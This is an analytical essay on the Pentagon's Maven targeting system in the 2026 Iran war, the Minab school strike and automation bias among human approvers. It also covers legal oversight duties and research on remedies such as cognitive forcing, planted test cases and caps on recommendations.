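The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's successor to the Pentagon programme that once searched drone footage for objects. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, says 179 data feeds now go into Maven (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). An officer who clicks on a location may see radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications together.

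Maven also includes language models, among them Anthropic's Claude, but accounts differ on what they did in Iran. Manson says they sped up the steps that lead to a decision but did not find targets in images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New Indian Express, *The Washington Post* reported that Maven generated and prioritised targets. These accounts could all be true if people had entered most of the sites and the language model helped sort them and write them up, but outsiders can't tell whether that happened without the system's logs.

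The number of targets is easier to establish, but most of the figures come from the American government, which had an interest in advertising the campaign's speed.

| Period | Targets reported | Average per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | more than 2,000 | 500 |
| First 10 days | about 6,000 | 600 |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | 342 |

The figure in the second row comes from Defense Department officials, according to Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, and counts targets that the military used Maven to identify and bomb. The other rows count everything American forces struck. The 38-day total comes from a White House tally reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day's total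 as a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven.

These figures do not show how long anyone spent on each target. Planners had prepared many of the sites before the war, so they could have spent weeks studying a building that was bombed in the first hour. Manson also points out that many other targets were probably moving, and an officer would have had to judge those on the spot.

Maven can process far more targets than American forces struck. Manson told GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that language models had raised its capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes exercises in which 20 soldiers did work that had once taken 2,000, with a goal of one decision every 3.6 seconds. If the 20 soldiers shared those decisions equally, each would have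 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but not to find out who has moved into a building.

Manson also described an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is the closest thing in public to an American operator's account of automation bias, but it is second-hand. GZERO Media does not specify when or where it happened, so it may not come from the Iran war. It is also unclear whether the targets he accepted were wrong. If nearly all of them were right and someone else checked them later, his clicking may have done little harm.

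It is also unclear how often Maven was right. Tech Brew reports that in American military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. An officer who knew this would have good reason to look at the pictures herself. But the figures predate the war by about two years and measure only whether the software could tell, say, a truck from a tree, not how well it combined intelligence reports or ranked sites.

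### How a school stayed on the target list

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives at least 168, a figure attributed to UN and Iranian officials. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), a separate UN communication in July repeated the higher figure as information received, not as a final count.

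The Pentagon opened an investigation into the strike on a school in Iran in March but had not published its report by late October. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) cited unnamed sources who said officials intended to wait until after the elections. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing.

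Most public information about the inquiry comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It appears to be a Bloomberg investigation, because The Straits Times credits Bloomberg with the same findings. Several other newspapers have retold it, including the Hindustan Times in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, but these retellings do not independently confirm it.

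The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which dates the wall separating the school from the compound to between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. But the American targeting database still listed the site as a military facility.

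An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to that database. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing problems with it in 2020.

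*The New York Times* reported that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because the pitch and the painted walls were already there in about 2019, seven years before the strike. The officials' images may have been older or less clear, or someone may have looked at the school without recognising it. An army would prevent the first mistake by buying newer images and the second by training people to read them.

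In late February, the government demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes.

The time spent on each site depends on how many people do the work and how long the list is. Suppose ten people spend six hours on a list of 100 sites, which allows 36 minutes of one person's time for each. If the same ten people spend ten minutes on 1,000 sites, that falls to six seconds. In six seconds, someone can read that a building is listed as a naval facility but can't open a recent photograph to check whether it still is one.

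Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. If the officials are right, the staff made a particular kind of error of omission. They may have been reassured by the absence of a warning that nobody had designed Maven to give, whereas polyp-detection software that draws no box has at least scanned for a polyp.

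These officers needed to know that a recommendation from Maven did not mean anyone had confirmed the underlying record, rather than why it had ranked the school where it did. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, and that people who use such tools often have an understanding of them that differs from the contract. An on-screen note of when someone last verified the entry might have been more useful than an explanation of the ranking.

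### Several reviewers and one false record

Intelligence analysts, image specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before anyone launches a missile. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the Minab site was military remained high throughout this process.

Adding reviewers does not help much to catch a false record if they all trust the same database entry. If five reviewers each had an even and independent chance of noticing the error, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time, but reviewers who trust the same entry are not independent. A lawyer may correctly conclude that a naval headquarters is a lawful target, and a weapons specialist may correctly choose a missile that will destroy it, without either of them checking whether it is still a naval headquarters.

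A civilian-harm team might have been more independent, because its work includes finding out which civilians are near a target. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the school, and the officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. If checking a site takes an hour, one person working ten hours a day would need 100 days to check 1,000 sites. Ten people would need ten days, so even the old team could have been too small for the opening attack.

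Another procedure, target vetting, was optional and checked whether the intelligence behind a target was accurate. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone started vetting them. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN story that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated target intelligence. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the claim, so it needs confirmation from CNN's own report or the Pentagon's. If the claim is true, the main failure was that commanders could see the data was old and went ahead anyway, so a better display would have made little difference.

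### People, records or software

Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a commercial interest in saying this, and its claim about responsibility is more about its contract than about what caused the strike. But software that works as designed can still recommend a school as a target if its records are wrong, as with the false barracks entry.

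Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, also blames people. He told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, the army had already lost much of the skill needed to check Maven's output by the time it got Maven. The software would not have caused this loss, though officers who now rely on it may have less chance to regain the skill.

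The officials who described the inquiry nevertheless listed excessive reliance on AI among the causes. They may be right, but they work for the organisation that struck the school, and it is less damaging to conclude that staff trusted the software too much than that commanders gave no one time to check. Their other findings, on the deadline and the staff cuts, do hold the leadership responsible, though.

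No published evidence establishes that AI nominated the school. The site was already classified as military and, according to the officials, entered Maven with other potential targets. In EconoTimes's summary, Maven then recommended the site. The Los Angeles Times wrote only that it "emerged" as a recommended target, which could mean that the software ranked it highly or that planners using the software chose it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people make the final decisions on what to strike. Retired General David Petraeus believes that a person did so here, but that is his own assessment.

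A planner with a paper list could have made the same mistake, because the false entry was in the database. But a smaller, slower campaign might never have reached the school, or might have left someone time to look at a recent photograph. Maven may therefore have contributed to the strike by making such a long list possible, even if it processed every entry correctly.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many. Officers now have some basis for expecting Maven to find stale records, but those who expect this may look for such records less carefully themselves. The functions also can't use an analyst's note if it is stored in a tool that isn't connected to Maven.

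### How often checks succeed

An inquiry into a disaster starts with an error that every check missed, and that error alone does not show how often the checks work. Suppose one army has a list of 1,000 sites with 20 false entries, and its reviewers remove 19. Another army has a list of the same length with one false entry, and its reviewers miss it. Each army then attacks one school and faces the same headlines, even though the first army's reviewers caught 95% of the errors and the second army's caught none.

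The first army's reviewers might also have removed 300 lawful targets by mistake. An inquiry into the one school would not uncover those mistakes or the 19 successes.

Even the number of wrongful strikes in Iran is disputed. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House claimed that all of the more than 13,000 targets were legitimate, while *The New York Times* and others reported the destruction of civilian buildings. Dividing the one known school strike by 13,000 would not give an error rate for Maven or for the reviewers. Nobody has published how many sites the reviewers rejected, or how many of those were civilian.

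The Patriot record has a similar gap. The public knows how many missiles the batteries engaged and which friendly aircraft they shot down, but not how often a crew saw a false missile label and held its fire. Those cases left no wreckage and may not have been reported.

The Vincennes investigators could at least compare the crew's accounts with the data Aegis had recorded. If Maven records each recommendation, how long an officer spent on it and the reason for any rejection, the Pentagon could make the same comparison for thousands of targets, including those that nobody struck.

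## Legal duties of the approver and tests of remedies

A log might show that an officer spent eight seconds on a target, but whether that breached a duty depends on what the law requires of the approver. Several laws and policies give the approver duties, and most of them assume that she understands something about the system or the case, though they differ in what she has to understand.

### European rules on oversight

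Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of these rules. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

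These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their developer significantly changes the design, though a separate rule applies to public authorities.

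The Omnibus also softened a general duty to teach staff about AI. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), employers must now take measures to support staff knowledge of AI but need not ensure that any individual reaches a sufficient level. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for high-risk systems.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 does not apply to software that only armed forces use to choose targets.

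### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but then the person can usually demand that a human intervene. An organisation can't avoid the article by having an employee click "approve". Guidelines from European data-protection authorities say that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

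In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related case, in which a bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA denied having decided anything.

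The court did not say how strongly a person must rely on an algorithm's output. The Polish job-centre clerks who rarely changed a profile might have relied on it strongly enough, but the Virginia judges who followed the recommendation for 44% of low-risk defendants probably did not. Agreeing with a recommendation does not by itself prove heavy reliance on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula is not enough because most people could not follow it, but it may be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

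Such an account helps her contest a refusal, for example if the company thinks she has moved house five times in a year when she has moved only once. If she contests the refusal, the safeguard is a human reviewer, who has to be able to judge her case without simply deferring to the score again.

### Duties in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The article doesn't mention software. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions.

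"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A Patriot crew with one minute to identify a missile can check less than a planner with a week. The standard is harder to apply when the army itself causes the time pressure. If commanders demand 1,000 targets by morning, an officer may truthfully say that she had no time to look for a recent photograph. But the duty also binds the people who planned the attack, who could have chosen fewer targets.

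An officer can meet this duty without knowing why the software ranked a site highly. What she needs is evidence about the site.

US Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to have displays that trained operators can readily understand. It applies to weapons, so it covers a missile that selects its own target but largely leaves out software that recommends a target to an officer.

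The directive may soon change. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". His examples were weapons, such as a space-based missile interceptor, so a new version could still omit decision support. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that a presidential memorandum later gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy on autonomous weapons.

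The same story describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and holds commanders responsible whatever automated tools they use. It also forecasts a shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

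The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI more broadly but is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its training clause, under which people who use these systems or approve their use should "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of the systems and learn to reduce the risk of automation bias. They also cite a provisional May 2025 text from a United Nations group on autonomous weapons, under which states are to detect and correct automation bias as far as possible.

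O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly has added a provision to the annual US defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. A person can have that authority without having the means to check what she authorises.

The table gives the main kind of understanding each rule calls for. It includes the American exemption for clinical software when a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

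| Rule | Who has to understand | What they have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer | What an output means and when it is reliable |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human reviewer | How to judge the case without the system |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Person affected | Why the output arose |
| US clinical software exemption | Clinician | Why the output arose and how to judge the case without it |
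| Precautions in attack | Planner or commander | How to judge the target without the system |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapon operator | What an output means and when the weapon is reliable |
| Political Declaration | User or approver | When the system is reliable |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a check or a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

### Whether the rules ask for something people can do

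*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. They typically allow a government to use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, so the condition offers little protection. In his view, it can also do harm, because it legitimises flawed algorithms that a government might otherwise have had to reject and lets officials and vendors blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

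Much of the experimental evidence supports Green, including the finding that readers missed cancers their software had also missed. But his claim is too general if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well. Allegheny's screeners caught many scores that were too low, and people corrected most of an AI's mistakes about birds. Each office has to test whether its staff can catch its own system's errors, and Green's proposal would require this. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

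A common reply is that accountability needs a named person, because if a strike kills a family and nobody approved it, a court would have no one to question. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon designate one accountable individual in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force.

Naming an approver might also change how carefully she checks. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that commanders currently have an incentive to defer to AI. A commander who trusts his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say that he used the most advanced tool available. A rule that made commanders answer for the decision either way would remove that excuse. However, Mosier and colleagues' attempt to make pilots feel accountable did not significantly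 improve their performance.

An army may also name the wrong person as responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer with only a few seconds to check each site would be in that position. The person who set the deadline had more control over whether anyone could check the sites, so an army that wants accountability should name that person as well.

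The reply gives a good reason to require a signature, but it doesn't answer Green's objection, because a signature is not evidence that the signer could have caught the mistake.

### Making people slow down

Few remedies have had a randomised trial in real work. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of an on-screen alert that nearly blocked clinicians from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. The researchers randomised 1,981 clinicians at two American medical centres to the alert or a control group. Clinicians in the alert group gave up the order after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had experienced delays in treatment they needed.

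The trial is only indirect evidence about remedies for automation bias, because that alert made it harder to reject the software's warning, while a remedy has to make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. The trial does show that obstacles change what busy professionals do and can hurt people when the professional was right.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to swap ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

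Cognitive forcing reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions but did not eliminate the problem. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so in an office these designs might help the most reflective staff more than those who need more help.

A compulsory 30-second wait on each of the benefits office's 2,880 flags would add 24 hours of work. A caseworker could spend the wait reading the claimant's payslips, but she could also spend it answering a message. The experiment was too short to show what she would do after six months, when she might find the pause as easy to ignore as a daily drug alert.

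### Recording a judgement first

Besides affecting accuracy, asking people to write down their own answer before they see the advice creates a record of their unaided judgement. An employer could use this record to see whether their skills are declining.

Evidence is mixed on whether judging a case before seeing the AI's answer protects people from wrong advice. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who read the scan first followed the AI's false output almost as often as those who saw its answer first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a larger effect among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

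So the procedure may make people reject more recommendations without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The earlier reviewer overrides 40% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. With a system that is right 90% of the time, she and the system reach 8,950 right decisions in 10,000 cases. If writing down her answer first raised those rates to 50% and 10%, she would correct 100 more errors but overturn 450 more correct recommendations, and the total would fall to 8,600.

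The approver might still be worth having. If acting on wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total harm falls from 6,450 units to 5,900. Many people would accept more rejections of right advice in exchange for fewer wrong approvals when the decision is about military targets, where a wrong approval can kill a family. A hospital that has to find and treat sepsis quickly might not accept that exchange.

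### Training on the system's mistakes

Both the AI Act and the Political Declaration rely on people being aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested training meant to create that awareness. People who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed fewer wrong instructions, but they were no better at noticing events that the system failed to announce. An operator who has been warned to be careful with recommendations can check each one that appears, but the warning doesn't help her know when to look for events the system has missed.

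In the same experiment, pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. This bears on the AI Act, which requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on remote biometric identification, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. But the pairs in the experiment worked together, and two people who can't see each other's answers may do better. Hay's Modern War Institute article describes NASA experiments in which crews with automated checklists followed wrong cues more often and talked to each other less than crews with paper ones.

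People may learn more from seeing a system fail than from hearing that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated plant with software that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the software make a few wrong diagnoses, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen failures checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. With so few participants, the study is better evidence about how much people checked than about how many wrong diagnoses they accepted.

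Hay wants the Army to do something similar at its combat training centres. Soldiers already practise with a map and compass in case GPS fails, and he would have them practise with AI output that is missing, wrong or manipulated by an enemy. He also wants researchers to vary sleep, stress and pace and measure how each affects soldiers' use of AI. Neither proposal has produced results yet. West Point's training is only a possible reason why its cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians.

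### Planted test cases

Airports test security screeners on the job with software called threat image projection, which occasionally adds a picture of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to, the software shows that the image was a test.

Planted cases are meant partly to counter people's tendency to miss rare things when searching. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. In later experiments with simulated luggage, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer rare targets. Much of the change came from people answering "yes" more readily, which also produces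 more false alarms.

This is good laboratory evidence for the principle but weaker evidence for the practice, because no published randomised trial seems to have measured whether airports that use planted images find more real weapons. For decision-support systems, *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* suggests deliberately giving people wrong AI output to see whether they notice, but this is also only a proposal.

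An agency would have to plant correct recommendations with known answers as well as wrong ones. Otherwise a caseworker could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The test would also be slow. If one case in a hundred contained a planted error and a caseworker reviewed 48 cases a day, she would need about 42 working days to see 20 planted errors. If she caught eight, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Results pooled across a whole department would be enough to judge the department, but 20 planted errors are hardly enough to judge one caseworker.

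Planted errors are also dangerous if someone acts on them. An airport screener who makes a mistake on a planted image only gets a message on the screen, but a false target must never reach a missile crew. An army could plant errors more safely in exercises, although officers might then be more alert than on an ordinary day. A child-protection agency could use invented reports.

### Fewer recommendations

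Another remedy is to give people only as many recommendations as they can properly check. The nearest evidence comes from drug alerts. In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared a hospital that sorted its alerts by severity with one that did not. Clinicians accepted 29% of the alerts that interrupted them at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

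The comparison was not randomised, and the staff or patients at the two hospitals may have differed in other ways. It also measured how often clinicians accepted alerts, and accepting an irrelevant alert is no improvement. At the hospital that sorted its alerts, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe ones, but this figure is even less informative because the software did not let them proceed without complying.

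No published trial appears to have capped the number of targets that a military system may recommend, so the case for a cap rests on arithmetic. If an army has 50 analysts who each need an hour to check a target and work ten hours a day, it can check 500 targets a day. A cap of 500 a day would stop commanders from treating unchecked targets as checked, though it would not make the analysts any better at checking. However, an army that attacks only 500 sites on the first day may find the others empty or better defended on the second.

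### Practice without the system, and the age of the data

Bainbridge suggested regular unaided practice in 1983, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. But no trial seems to have tested whether operators of a decision-support system are better at catching its errors if they regularly practise without it.

Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still worked without the software on some days, and their detection rate in that unaided work fell. If AI caused the fall, unaided work alone did not prevent it. Practice might need to include feedback, such as a colleague who examines the same colon and points out what the doctor missed. It should also train the skills that operators struggle with. Airline pilots kept their ability to control the aircraft with little practice but struggled to recognise a failed instrument,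 so an hour of hand flying might train what they already do well.

Showing where data came from and how old it is would address errors such as the false barracks entry, but this remedy is also untested. The closest result is from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that a red message about an unusual flat helped people correct the model's price. According to NDTV, several targeting experts hope for automated checks that would compare data with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine.

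Such a display should give the date when someone last had evidence of what a building was used for. People reportedly reviewed the school in Minab several times after 2019 without correcting its entry, so a "last reviewed" date might have been recent and reassured everyone. An officer who sees "last confirmed 2013" also needs time to find newer evidence and permission to leave the site off the list until she does.

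### Redesigning the review of targets

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives with no power to pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems among the subjects and names five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Green made the same point about civilian algorithms.

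Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. They also want the Pentagon to keep logs and the models' written reasoning, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. The written reasoning would be less reliable than the logs, since it often omits what influenced the model's output. A requirement for careful review will have little effect unless the army assigns people to do it or accepts fewer targets.

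An article in War on the Rocks argues that existing forms of review can't work at the speed of AI-assisted targeting. By its calculation, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is true only if one team handles all the strikes in turn. With 20 teams working in parallel, each decision could take almost half an hour. The article's main proposal, which does not depend on the figure, is to use AI as a "live red team", a second system that looks for legal, ethical and strategic reasons not to attack each recommended target.

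A second system, acting as a red team, could help officers decide which targets to examine most closely. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommended targets are civilian, and that the red team objects to 60% of those and to 10% of the others. Officers would have 110 objections to examine, 12 of them correct. They could spend about nine times as long on each as they could if they examined all 1,000 targets. The other eight civilian sites would get no objection, and officers might examine them less carefully than before.

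The figures would be much worse if both systems relied on the same records. If their shared database listed the clinic as a barracks, the red team would find no legal objection to attacking it. Nobody has published a test of this, but an army could run one before a war by planting known false entries in an exercise and counting how many the officers caught with and without the red team.

Some of the judgements the article says should be protected would be hard to test. In British targeting, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. The article describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is responsible for many deaths and also secretly discussing a ceasefire. He is about to leave a compound near an important cultural site, and nobody knows where he will go next. A red team might remind the officer about the talks. But an experimenter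 could not score her answer as right or wrong, because experienced officers who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether to strike.
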